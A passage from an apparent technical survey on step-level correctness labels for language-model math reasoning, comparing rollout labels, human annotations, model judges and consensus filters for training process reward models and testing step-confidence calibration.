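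The completer's ability has a similar effect. In Theron's experiments, the four models that continued from a first error succeeded between 3.0% and 21.4% of the time. If each model had its average chance of success from every prefix, eight rollouts would label the erroneous step "correct" 22% of the time with the least successful model and 85% of the time with the most successful. The true figures would be lower because some prefixes are harder to recover from than others, but the labels would still depend heavily on which model wrote the continuations.

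A valid step can also easily get a label of 0 on a problem the completer finds hard. By the usual 95% standard, the eight failures behind that label are compatible with any success probability up to 31%.

Li and colleagues examine the opposite case, in which a step is labeled "correct" because one or two rollouts happened to succeed. They call such steps "pseudo-positives" and calculate how likely one is from the number of successes. For example, if all success probabilities are equally likely before any rollouts and one rollout in 16 succeeds, there is a 95% chance that the step's success probability is below a quarter. If four succeed, the chance is 43%. The hard label is 1 in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the counts as well as the labels.

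The choice between hard and soft labels can change the apparent accuracy of a whole dataset. In the visual-reasoning set of 3.17 million steps, the average soft label is 0.857, but only 3.6% of steps had no successful rollout, so about 96% are correct under hard labels. A model that gave every step 86% confidence would therefore look well calibrated against the soft labels but about ten points underconfident against the hard ones.

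### The final answer as a single rollout

A model generates each token of a solution based on all the tokens before it, so the text after step $t$ is one sample of how the model continues from the prefix ending at that step. Checking the solution's final answer therefore gives every step a rollout label with $k = 1$ and the generating model as completer. Hard and soft labels are identical in this case because a single rollout either succeeds or fails.

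Zhao compared a model's confidence in each step with whether the final answer was correct. That label is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the success probability, with a standard error of 0.5 when that probability is one half. The comparison therefore tests whether step confidence is calibrated as a forecast of the model's own success. If it is, about 70% of the steps the model rates at 70% should come from solutions that end correctly. A hard label from eight rollouts lacks this property, so in this respect the final answer is the better label, even though it takes less compute.

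A model can also learn the probability of success from many noisy labels that record only whether a final answer was correct. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) trains a verifier on these labels alone, and the verifier then gives each step a probability of reaching the correct answer. If seven in ten solutions with similar beginnings succeed, the best prediction for such a beginning is 0.7, even though each label records only success or failure. The confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues is trained on the same kind of label, so its output is also a prediction of success.

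Single-rollout labels have two weaknesses that separate rollouts avoid. First, all the steps in a solution share the same rollout, so a thousand ten-step solutions supply 10,000 labels but only 1,000 independent outcomes. Error bars that ignore this could be too narrow by a factor of about three. Second, the labels stop being a fair sample if researchers select solutions by their final answers. Zheng and colleagues balanced ProcessBench this way, so new rollouts from the same prefixes would show how often the models succeed, but the final answers in the dataset do not.

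### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Running eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, which Ding and colleagues call a prohibitive amount of computation for solutions that are probably correct anyway. Luo and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind reduced the computation with their OmegaPRM algorithm. Following Lightman and colleagues, they reasoned that training a process reward model only requires labels up to the first error, so the algorithm searches for that error instead of testing every step.

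The search works by halving. Suppose a ten-step solution has a wrong final answer and its first error is at step 7:

1. Run eight rollouts from the end of step 5. At least one succeeds, so the error must be in steps 6 to 10.
2. Run eight from the end of step 8. None succeeds, so the error is in steps 6 to 8.
3. Run eight from the end of step 7. None succeeds, so the error is at step 6 or 7.
4. Run eight from the end of step 6. At least one succeeds, so the error is at step 7.

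Binary search finds the error in a ten-step solution with three or four tests, depending on where the error is. At eight rollouts per test, that takes 24 to 32 rollouts, compared with 80 if every step were tested. The difference grows with the length of the solution because the number of rollouts in the search rises with the logarithm of the number of steps. A 100-step solution would need 800 rollouts if every step were tested, but at most 56 with binary search.

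The search is guaranteed to find the error only if every prefix before the error produces at least one success and every prefix from the error onwards produces none. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption of "no false positives or negatives", and they acknowledge that their labels contain both. The search never goes back to correct a mistaken test. If the first five steps are correct but all eight rollouts from step 5 fail, the algorithm looks for the error in those five steps and will certainly put it in the wrong place.

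Suppose the completer in this example succeeds 30% of the time from valid prefixes and 5% of the time from prefixes that contain the error. Each test then has a 94% chance of giving the right result on a valid prefix and a 66% chance on one that contains the error. All four tests must be right, so the search finds step 7 only 39% of the time. Testing every step and picking the first with no successes would find it 46% of the time. Most of the inaccuracy therefore comes from the hard labels, and the rest comes from the search.

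*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies a general form of this problem, in which each test succeeds with some probability and the search must find where that probability crosses a threshold. The simple solution is to repeat each test often enough that an error at any stage is unlikely. But the theory requires the probability to move in only one direction along the sequence, which is not true of reasoning steps. The probability may be low at the start of a hard problem, rise once the model gets past the main difficulty, and drop after an error. Eight failures near the start would then send the search in the wrong direction, even if the steps were valid.

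To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 rollouts on each of the 12,000 training questions and dropped those the model never solved or always solved. Valid steps would look wrong on questions it never solved, and errors would look harmless on questions it always solved. This filter is sensible for training data, but a calibration test on the remaining questions would leave out the easiest and hardest ones. For example, a question that the model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of being dropped because all 32 rollouts fail.

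OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches them for further errors, so one question can supply many labels. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. In choosing which rollout to search next, it favours those that ended in a wrong answer even though the prefix had a high success rate. Such mistakes can be very useful for training a reward model, but favouring them overrepresents cases in which a confident model was wrong, much as the second phase of PRM800K did.

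A search provides less information about each solution than testing every step. In the ten-step example, it estimates a success probability for only four of the prefixes, and the others have an inferred verdict or none. Luo and colleagues let a step be any run of consecutive tokens and aim to cut a solution of average length into 16 pieces, regardless of line breaks. Their labels may therefore not line up with confidence ratings that a model gives at the end of each written step. For a calibration study, testing every rated step is usually worth the extra computation.

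### Choosing a threshold

Zhang and colleagues recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. They compared this rule with stricter ones on 3 million training samples with eight rollouts per step, training a series of process reward models on labels with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. They then measured how well each model chose the best of eight solutions and found the first errors in ProcessBench. Performance on both tests fell as the threshold rose.

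Li and colleagues found the same pattern in visual reasoning with 16 rollouts per step. They trained two models on each kind of label and tested them against human step labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a model finds with the share of steps it flags that are actually wrong, averaged over the test set on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
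|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 16 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| At least 2 successes | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| At least 3 successes | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft label | 61.5 | 62.2 |

Their explanation is that when a step has a low success rate, the step may be wrong and the completer lucky, or the step may be valid and the problem hard. A stricter threshold rejects some wrong steps that had lucky completions, but it also labels valid steps on hard problems as wrong, which seems to do more harm.

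The evidence on soft labels is less consistent. Luo and colleagues found that a reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on a small test set of their own, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on their full data, but hard labels did much better once they kept only the solutions where a model judge agreed with the rollouts about the error. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving a valid step a soft label below 1 blurs the distinction the reward model should learn.

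These experiments measure how useful a label is for training, not whether it is a good standard for calibration. A reward model is trained on millions of labels and can do well even if many are wrong, as long as it doesn't learn a misleading pattern from the errors. Its developers then judge it on another task with other labels. A calibration test uses the rollout label itself as the standard, so any change in the share of steps labelled "correct" directly affects the score.

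If the completer succeeds from each step exactly half the time, a model that gives every step a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated. But with eight rollouts per step and a threshold of one success, 99.6% of the steps are labeled "correct", so the model looks severely underconfident. A threshold of four successes labels 64% of the steps correct, and a threshold of seven labels only 3.5% correct, which makes the same model look severely overconfident. The average soft label (the fraction of rollouts that succeed) is 50%, which matches the model's forecast. To test confidence as a forecast of success, researchers should use soft labels without a threshold, even if a threshold works better for training.

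If the confidence refers to whether the step is correct, soft labels are no longer the obvious choice, because a valid step on a hard problem should count as fully correct. A threshold might reasonably replace a human verdict. But the right threshold would depend on the completer, the number of rollouts and the difficulty of the problems, so researchers would have to set it by comparing rollout labels with human labels on similar solutions.

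## Where human and rollout labels disagree

Human and rollout labels tend to match because mistakes tend to lead to wrong answers. But a valid step doesn't guarantee success, and an invalid one doesn't rule it out. With hard rollout labels, there are four combinations:

| Human verdict | Rollout label "correct" | Rollout label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | Agreement | False alarm: the completer fails from a valid prefix |
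| Invalid step | Missed error: the completer repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer despite it | Agreement |

A disagreement is a *false alarm* or a *missed error* only if the human verdict is the standard. Neither would be a mistake to someone who only wanted to know the completer's chance of success.

### How the disagreements arise

A false alarm, where a valid step is labeled "wrong", can happen just because the problem is hard. Suppose a completer solves a competition problem 5% of the time. A valid but routine first step leaves that chance about the same, so all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time and the step is labeled "wrong". If the completer solved the problem 75% of the time, all eight would fail only about once in 65,000 attempts. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps. If the completer has a 20% chance of success from each of five valid steps,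 the probability of at least one false alarm is 60%.

A weak completer can also agree with human annotators by accident. If it never solves a problem, every step gets the label "wrong", including any that really are invalid. The invalid steps count as agreement, although the rollouts contain no information about them.

One cause of missed errors is repair. In the flawed solution to Ana's problem, which goes wrong with 5 × 4 = 25 at step 2, the invented success probabilities from that step on were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. If a researcher runs eight rollouts from each step and takes the first step with no successes as the error, the result will vary as follows:

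| First step with no successes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Step 2, the actual error | 17% |
| Step 3 | 55% |
| Step 4 | 26% |
| None | 2% |

The rollouts will most likely place the error one step too late, because the completer can often redo a single multiplication but is less likely to recover as more of the working depends on the 25.

In other cases, a flawed step leads to the right answer without any repair by the completer. In the GSM8K example from Mavi and colleagues, the answer depends only on the sum of two ages, and the invented ages of 5 and 15 have the right sum. Any completer that accepts them and calculates correctly will get the right answer, so neither more rollouts nor a stronger completer would change the "correct" label. A careful annotator would still reject the step because it states an assumption as a fact. The same numbers would be acceptable if the model had explained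 that only the sum mattered and that the ages were an example.

### Direct comparisons

Three studies compare rollout labels with human labels for the same steps or solutions.

| Study | Human labels | Completer | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 160 steps from GSM8K | LLaMA2-70B, 4 rollouts | Verdict on a step | 86% |
| *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* | PRM800K test set | Seven Qwen2.5 models | Verdict on a step | 61% to 67% |
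| Ding and colleagues | ProcessBench | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 rollouts | Position of the first error, if any | 43.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8 rollouts | Position of the first error, if any | 48.2% |

The percentages in the last two rows look much worse partly because the test is stricter. To find the first error, the rollout labels must be right for that step and every step before it. If each label independently had an 86% chance of matching the human one, all the labels in a five-step solution would match only 47% of the time. Most ProcessBench problems are also much harder than those in GSM8K.

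The 86% figure comes from a manual check that found about 22 disagreements. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. A smaller completer with 13 billion parameters reached 85%, while two methods that matched each step against reference solutions reached about 75% at best. The check therefore supports rollouts as the better automatic method for easy problems. But it does not give an error rate for the dataset that Wang and colleagues later built, because they used a different completer, with 7 billion parameters, and eight rollouts per step instead of four. About 270,000 of the dataset's 440,000 solutions were also for MATH problems, which the check did not cover.

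Agreement was lower on PRM800K, and larger completers did not improve it. A general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model matched the human verdict on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. These percentages also depend on the share of steps the annotators accepted. If they accepted 60% of the steps, a rule that called every step correct would agree with them on 60%.

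Ding and colleagues give the most detail on where the labels disagree. They ran four completers, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen2.5-Math, on the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. They also had each completer attempt each problem 16 times from scratch to estimate its solve rate on that problem. They compared the first step at which all eight rollouts failed with the first error marked by human experts.

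The rollouts usually placed the error too early, or found one in an error-free solution, on problems that the completer rarely solved. This held for all four completers, as expected if false alarms come mainly from hard problems. When the rollouts placed the error too late, the pattern varied by model. These cases clustered on problems that the stronger Qwen model usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its ability to correct errors, whereas they were spread more evenly for the Llama model.

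The rollouts disagreed with the experts on 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Qwen model's advantage is small given that it specializes in mathematics, probably because a completer that produces fewer false alarms also repairs more errors. Many of the disagreements are minor. On problems that the completer solved at least 75% of the time, when the rollouts marked the wrong step as the error, that step was usually close to the true error and usually after it, as in Ana's problem.

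Some of the mismatch may come from the human labels, since the experts often disagreed at first about where an error was. A rollout label one step away from the final human label may match one expert's original choice.

The link with solve rates suggests a correction. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the soft label and $s$ is the completer solve rate for the problem, Ding and colleagues use

$$\tilde{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{\hat{y}_t}{s},\, 1\right).$$

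Suppose the completer solves a problem 25% of the time. A valid step from which it still succeeds 25% of the time now gets a label of 1 instead of 0.25, and an error that cuts its success rate to 5% gets 0.2. The formula is less useful for errors that the completer can repair. If the completer solves an easy problem 90% of the time and still succeeds 45% of the time after a mistake, the invalid step gets 0.5. The invented ages don't reduce the chance of success, so that step would get 1.

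Ding and colleagues apply the formula only to the steps just before the detected error, where late detection is most likely, and drop problems with low solve rates. The full procedure reduced the mismatch to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. Part of that improvement may come from leaving out the hardest problems. Leaving them out is reasonable when choosing training data but would bias a test of confidence.

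### Correct answers with flawed steps

If rollouts find no error anywhere in a solution, its final answer is almost certainly right, because a completer that continues from the last step has little to do except repeat the answer already there. The errors that rollouts miss completely are therefore nearly all in solutions with correct answers. Zheng and colleagues counted how many such solutions in ProcessBench contain an error:

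| Problems | Solutions with a correct answer | Number with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Using the final answer as the label would mark every step in these 521 solutions as correct. Rollouts could still catch some of the errors. Each solution reached the right answer once from the flawed step, but a completer starting there might reach it nine times in ten or one time in a hundred. The shares in the table therefore don't measure how often rollouts miss errors, but they do show that the opportunity for missed errors grows with difficulty.

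The shares also don't describe any single model, because Zheng and colleagues sampled solutions from both strong and weak models and left the weaker ones out of the Olympiad-level groups. They discarded solutions the experts couldn't agree on. They also counted missing justifications as errors, and an Olympiad problem gives a model more chances to omit one than a grade-school problem does. The rise with difficulty is more certain than the exact values, because it appeared for every model in the sample and Zhang and colleagues found it again when they checked correct-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand.

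The GSM8K value is the least certain because it is based on seven solutions. The cases Mavi and colleagues found make up 6.8% of all their GSM8K test cases, including those with wrong answers, so the share among correct answers must be higher, at least about twice the ProcessBench value. The two studies used different models, and one used labels from GPT-5 instead of humans. Either difference could explain the gap.

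Zheng and colleagues conclude that errors in solutions that reach correct answers could substantially invalidate rollout labels on difficult problems. Difficult problems also produce the most false alarms. A single solution to a hard competition problem can therefore contain both kinds of disagreement, with rollout labels marking a valid opening step as wrong and an unjustified claim near the end as correct.

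### Self-correction by the completer

Rollouts are especially likely to miss an error when the completer checks its own work. If a completer continues from 5 × 4 = 25, writes "wait, that should be 20", and goes on to the right answer, the rollout counts as a success for the faulty step, even though the correction is evidence against it.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes a way to remove these successes. A language model reads each successful rollout and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects or contradicts step $t$. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With $R_{j,t} = 1$ when rollout $j$ corrects step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the soft label becomes

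$$\tilde{y}_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]\,(1 - R_{j,t}).$$

The hard label is 1 ("correct") if at least one rollout still counts as a success. If two of eight rollouts from the faulty multiplication reach 12 dollars by correcting the 25, both now count as failures, so the soft label falls from 0.25 to 0 and the hard label changes from "correct" to "wrong".

When a 7-billion-parameter judge read the rollouts, agreement with the human labels in PRM800K rose for all seven completers, from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%. The gains were 3.6 to 7.2 percentage points for the three general-purpose models and 1.4 to 2.8 points for the four mathematics models. Explicit self-correction therefore explains part of the disagreement, but the labels still differ on almost a third of steps. The filter can't fix false alarms, because it only turns successes into failures. It also can't detect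 a harmless error like the invented ages, which no rollout needs to correct, and it may miss a completer that uses 20 instead of 25 without comment.

These results also suggest that better completers won't make rollout labels converge on human ones. A completer that can't solve a problem labels every step "wrong", while one that corrects every mistake labels every step "correct", even those that contain errors. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend matching the completer's ability to the difficulty of the problem. The completers in these comparisons were fairly small open models, so more capable ones would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors.

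### Reward models trained on each kind of label

Another way to compare the labels is to train process reward models (PRMs) on them, though this evidence is indirect because a PRM's performance also depends on its training problems and solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on their own rollout labels, on judge labels, and on the human labels in PRM800K. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. They also had each PRM choose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks and measured how often the chosen answer was right.

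| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average for finding errors despite the smaller sample. Rollout labels did best on GSM8K and far worse on the Olympiad-level problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted 41.3% of the error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. One would expect this if the rollouts had wrongly marked many correct steps as errors on hard problems.

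The 16-point gap between human and rollout labels could come partly from differences in the data. The human labels come from PRM800K, which contains GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. Its second phase favoured solutions that were convincing but wrong. The rollout labels are for solutions written by Qwen models. The 6-point gap between judge and rollout labels is easier to interpret, because both sets of labels cover the same problems and solutions.

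The ranking reversed when the PRMs chose among eight solutions, though their scores were within one percentage point of each other. None beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test rewarding correct answers even if the working is flawed. A PRM that detects the flaw may reject a solution with the right answer and lose a point. Wang and colleagues had also found that rollout labels beat PRM800K for choosing among solutions to MATH problems. They attribute this to their larger dataset and to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models they tested.

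A further test was limited to the 521 ProcessBench solutions with correct answers and flawed steps. A PRM trained on the *MATH-SHEPHERD* rollout labels found the first error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four groups of problems. A PRM trained from the same base model on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The PRM trained on rollout labels had apparently learned to accept errors that don't prevent a correct answer.

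The two kinds of PRM also need different methods for scoring a whole solution. If each step score is the probability that the step is valid, multiplying the scores gives a reasonable score for the solution. Zhang and colleagues found that this works for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, but that PRMs trained on rollouts do better if only the last step's score counts. A rollout-trained PRM's scores forecast success, so the last one already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying it by the earlier scores counts the same evidence repeatedly.

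Changing only the labels has a large effect on how well a process reward model (PRM) finds errors. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, removing self-corrected successes (rollouts that reach the right answer after fixing an earlier mistake) raised a PRM's average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, with the same 128,000 solutions. On MATH problems, the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first error rose from 21.5% to 41.9%, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.5%. One solution treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on the filtered labels scored it 42.6.

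Ding and colleagues' results complicate the case for human labels. Their process reward model (PRM), trained on 101,000 samples with corrected rollout labels, reached an average F1 of 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 of a PRM trained on the human-labeled PRM800K. But PRMs with similar averages can differ greatly in how often they reject valid work. On OlympiadBench, theirs found 44.9% of the errors, against 35.7% for the PRM800K model, and accepted only 45.4% of the error-free solutions, against 87.3%.

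### Noise, or a different quantity

These results support two interpretations of rollout labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats the correctness of a step as a property of the reasoning itself, which should not depend on which model continues from it. On this view, false alarms and missed errors are noise in the measurement of validity. This is a fair criticism of using rollout labels to decide which steps are correct, since 5 × 4 = 25 is wrong whether or not the completer repairs it.

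The alternative is to treat rollout labels as measurements of the chance of success, as Wang and colleagues do. A low label for a valid step on a hard problem is then accurate if the completer will probably fail. The step with the invented ages also counts as good, because it does not lower the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues, who criticize rollout labels, similarly separate PRMs, which should judge the current step, from *value models*, which predict success from that point. They say that training a PRM on rollouts brings the principles of a value model into it.

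The pattern of disagreement favours the second interpretation, at least for soft labels. If a completer has a 5% chance of success from a valid step, the step's soft label will approach 0.05, not 1, as the number of rollouts grows. More rollouts would remove random noise, but this difference is systematic and depends on the problem's difficulty and the completer's ability to repair mistakes. Hard labels are more difficult to defend under either interpretation, because they discard the success rate without reliably showing whether the step is valid.

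Zheng and colleagues argue that rollout labels depend too heavily on the completer to show whether another model's steps are correct. If the labels are treated as forecasts of success, that dependence is appropriate as long as the completer is the model whose confidence is being tested. The existing comparisons mostly don't meet this condition. Llama-3.1-8B wrote only 526 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, so most of its labels in the comparison by Ding and colleagues describe its chance of successfully finishing another model's work.

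## Labels from model judges, consensus filters and formal checks

PRM800K and ProcessBench cover solutions that other models wrote, so they lack confidence ratings from the model a researcher wants to test. The researcher usually has that model write new solutions and rate its confidence in each step, which leaves thousands of solutions to label. Human experts are too slow to label them all, and rollouts measure the chance of success rather than whether a step is valid. Many recent studies therefore use a *judge*, a strong language model that reads each solution and reports where it goes wrong.

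### What the judge reads and returns

Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 3,873 solutions by four smaller models. For each one, the judge received the problem, the dataset's reference solution and final answer, and the smaller model's complete solution with numbered steps. The prompt asked for the earliest step with an error, which could be an arithmetic mistake, a wrong operation or formula, a misread quantity, an unjustified or false assumption, or a step that does not follow. The judge returned the number of that step, or −1 if it found no error, and a one-sentence explanation.

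Theron removed the confidence ratings from the solutions before the judge saw them. A judge that saw "99%" next to a step might be more likely to accept it, and the labels would then partly depend on the ratings they were used to test.

Giving a model judge the reference solution helps it, as it helps human annotators, but also reveals whether the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the judge can infer that the solution contains an error. It may therefore miss more errors in flawed solutions that reach the right answer, where it lacks that clue.

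A judge can also assess something other than validity. In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that come with a supporting text. Their judge, Mistral-Small-24B, assessed whether the text supports each step, whether the step is coherent with earlier ones, and whether it is useful for supporting the conclusion. Suppose the model solving Ana's problem adds the remark "A pen costs less than a notebook," which is true but doesn't help to work out her change. A judge given Theron's prompt would have no reason to reject the remark, but a judge assessing usefulness might. A model that was 99% confident in the remark would then look overconfident, even though the remark is true.

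A step's usefulness also depends on what comes after it. If a solution ends in a wrong answer, a valid step that points towards the right answer could get a low label because it does not support the solution's conclusion.

Yu and colleagues combine these labels with other signals to adjust a model's confidence in its final answer. They do not use the labels to test confidence in individual steps, so the low calibration errors they report, such as 0.011 on the HotpotQA question set, apply only to final answers.

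### Checking the judge against people

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing a sample of its labels with human ones. Theron did this twice, first on 200 ProcessBench solutions and then on 30 solutions from his own study, which he marked without seeing the judge's labels. Mavi and colleagues reviewed 100 samples of GPT-5's labels from each of their two datasets, GSM8K and CoQA (conversational questions). The table adds 95% intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one from sampling error alone.

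| Study | What the judge had to get right | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theron | Exact first error in flawed ProcessBench solutions | 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% |
| Theron | No error in clean ProcessBench solutions | 97 of 100 | 92% to 99% |
| Theron | First error in the study's own solutions | 28 of 30 | 79% to 98% |
| Mavi and colleagues | Labels in each dataset | Above 96% of 100 | About 92% to 99% |

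The last interval assumes that 97 of the 100 labels were right. These samples are large enough to show that the judges do far better than guessing, and Theron had set a pass mark of only 60% in advance. But the samples are too small to distinguish a judge that is wrong 2% of the time from one that is wrong 7% of the time. Estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within two percentage points would take around 860 labels.

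A judge can also have high overall accuracy even if many of the steps it rejects are valid. Suppose 950 of 1,000 steps are valid, and a judge rejects 3% of the valid steps and 90% of the invalid ones. It is right about 97% of the time, but 28 or 29 of the 73 or 74 steps it rejects are valid. A validation should therefore report results for valid and invalid steps separately, as Theron's ProcessBench test does for whole solutions.

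Claude Opus 5.5 may have been trained on ProcessBench's labels, which have been public since 2024. The 30 new solutions avoid that problem, but they came from only two of the four models and all had wrong final answers. The hand check included none of the 231 solutions with correct answers in which the judge marked errors. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of clean solutions, as it did in ProcessBench, about 56 of the 231 would be false alarms. At 8%, the upper end of the interval, about 158 would be false alarms, more than two-thirds of the total. Theron repeated the main analysis without the 231 solutions and reached the same conclusion.

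The full dataset provides another check, because a judge that finds no error in a solution with a wrong final answer has missed one, unless the answer key or the grading program is at fault. The judge found no error in 32 of about 1,820 solutions with wrong answers, or just under 2%. For Phi-4, which did best on these problems, the figure was 7 of 68, or about 10%. Those seven solutions come from at most 25 problems, so the rate is uncertain, but it may mean that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Theron excluded all 32 solutions, which removed known labelling mistakes but also some of the errors that were hardest to find.

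### Errors that judge and model share

A model judge's mistakes do the most harm to a calibration test when the tested model would make the same ones. The two models were probably trained on much of the same text, so the judge may accept invalid steps that the tested model rates highly. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 steps, and 85 are valid. It is overconfident by ten percentage points. If the judge accepts all 85 valid steps and ten of the 15 invalid ones, 95 steps count as correct and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

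Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, located the first error in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, but in only 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. It accepted between 90.9% and 96.9% of the clean solutions across the benchmark's four groups. Some of its failures were errors placed at the wrong step rather than missed, but a judge like this will tend to make a set of hard solutions look more accurate than it is. OpenAI's o1-mini located the first error much more often, in 88.9% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Both models date from 2024, and current judges are probably better than either.

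A low miss rate limits the damage from shared errors, but the remaining misses may still fall on steps that the tested model also got wrong with high confidence. A judge from another developer may share fewer errors with the tested model. Theron used a judge from Anthropic and tested models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft. Mavi and colleagues tested several sources of confidence against GPT-5's labels, including GPT-4.1-mini, which is also from OpenAI. Any mistakes the two models share would make GPT-4.1-mini's ratings look better than they are.

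Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Yu and colleagues compared their judge with two larger ones, from the Qwen and Llama families, and found that the step labels matched 91.7% to 98.3% of the time. They conclude that the smaller judge is reliable. But the labels also match when all three judges mark the same false step as correct, so the comparison can reveal only errors that they don't all make.

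On three of that study's four question sets, the same judge assessed the steps and decided whether the final answer was correct. On the fourth, StrategyQA, a program compared the answer with the key. The table gives another suggestive result: the Brier score for confidence in the final answer before and after the researchers added the judge's step verdicts and other information about the reasoning.

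| Question set | Who or what graded the answer | Confidence score alone | With step verdicts and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Judge | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | Judge | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | Judge | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | Program | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The extra information helped a lot where the judge graded the answers and hardly at all where a program did. One possible reason is that a judge that wrongly accepts a line of reasoning also accepts the answer it leads to, so its verdicts on the steps predict its verdict on the answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct. But StrategyQA, where a program graded the answers, also differs in having yes-or-no questions. Bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer on such questions, which would make step verdicts less informative regardless of who or what did the grading.

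To measure this directly, researchers would need human labels for steps that the tested model had also rated. They could then check whether the judge misses more errors among the steps the model was sure of. ProcessBench could support a simpler test, since it contains solutions from both Qwen and Llama models. If a Qwen judge missed more errors in Qwen solutions than a Llama judge of similar overall accuracy did, and the reverse held for Llama solutions, that would be evidence that models in the same family share blind spots.

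### Keeping only the labels on which judge and rollouts agree

Rollouts and judges tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is some evidence that a label is right. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build a *consensus filter*. They labelled 860,000 solutions with both methods and kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error. The filter kept about 40% of these solutions and half of a later set of 3 million.

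A PRM trained on the 40% of the data that passed the filter was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge used in the filtering. Developers can discard most of their training data because they can generate more, and the data doesn't need to contain every kind of solution in its natural proportion.

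A calibration test does need those proportions, and the filter changes them. The table shows what would typically happen to five kinds of solution.

| Solution | Rollouts find | Judge finds | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake that the completer can't repair | Error at the right step | Error at the right step | Keep |
| Mistake that the completer often repairs at first | Error one step late | Error at the right step | Discard |
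| Valid work on a problem too hard for the completer | Error at an early step | No error | Discard |
| Flaw that does not affect the answer, seen by the judge | No error | Error at the right step | Discard |
| Flaw that does not affect the answer, missed by the judge | No error | No error | Keep as error-free |

The discarded solutions include valid work on hard problems, where it would be most useful to know whether a model's confidence is justified. The faulty multiplication in Ana's problem, 5 × 4 = 25, would often be discarded too, because eight rollouts are most likely to locate the error at the next step.

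The last two rows show a worse problem. One solution in Mavi and colleagues' study invents two ages with the right sum, and rollouts accept it. The filter discards this solution if the judge flags the unjustified assumption, because the two methods then disagree. If the judge misses the assumption, the filter keeps the solution and labels every step correct. So among flawed solutions that rollouts accept, the filter keeps only the ones with wrong labels.

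ProcessBench also discards disputed cases, but this removed about 30% of its solutions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' filter removed 50% to 60%. Their solutions, rollouts and judge all came from Qwen models, so the two labeling methods may be less independent than they appear. These points don't count against using the filter to train a PRM.

In a calibration study, people could read the disputed solutions and a random sample of the agreed ones to catch shared errors. Researchers could then weight the results to match the original proportions of disputed and agreed solutions. This would take far less time than reading every solution and would keep the hard cases in the test.

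### Checking steps in a proof assistant

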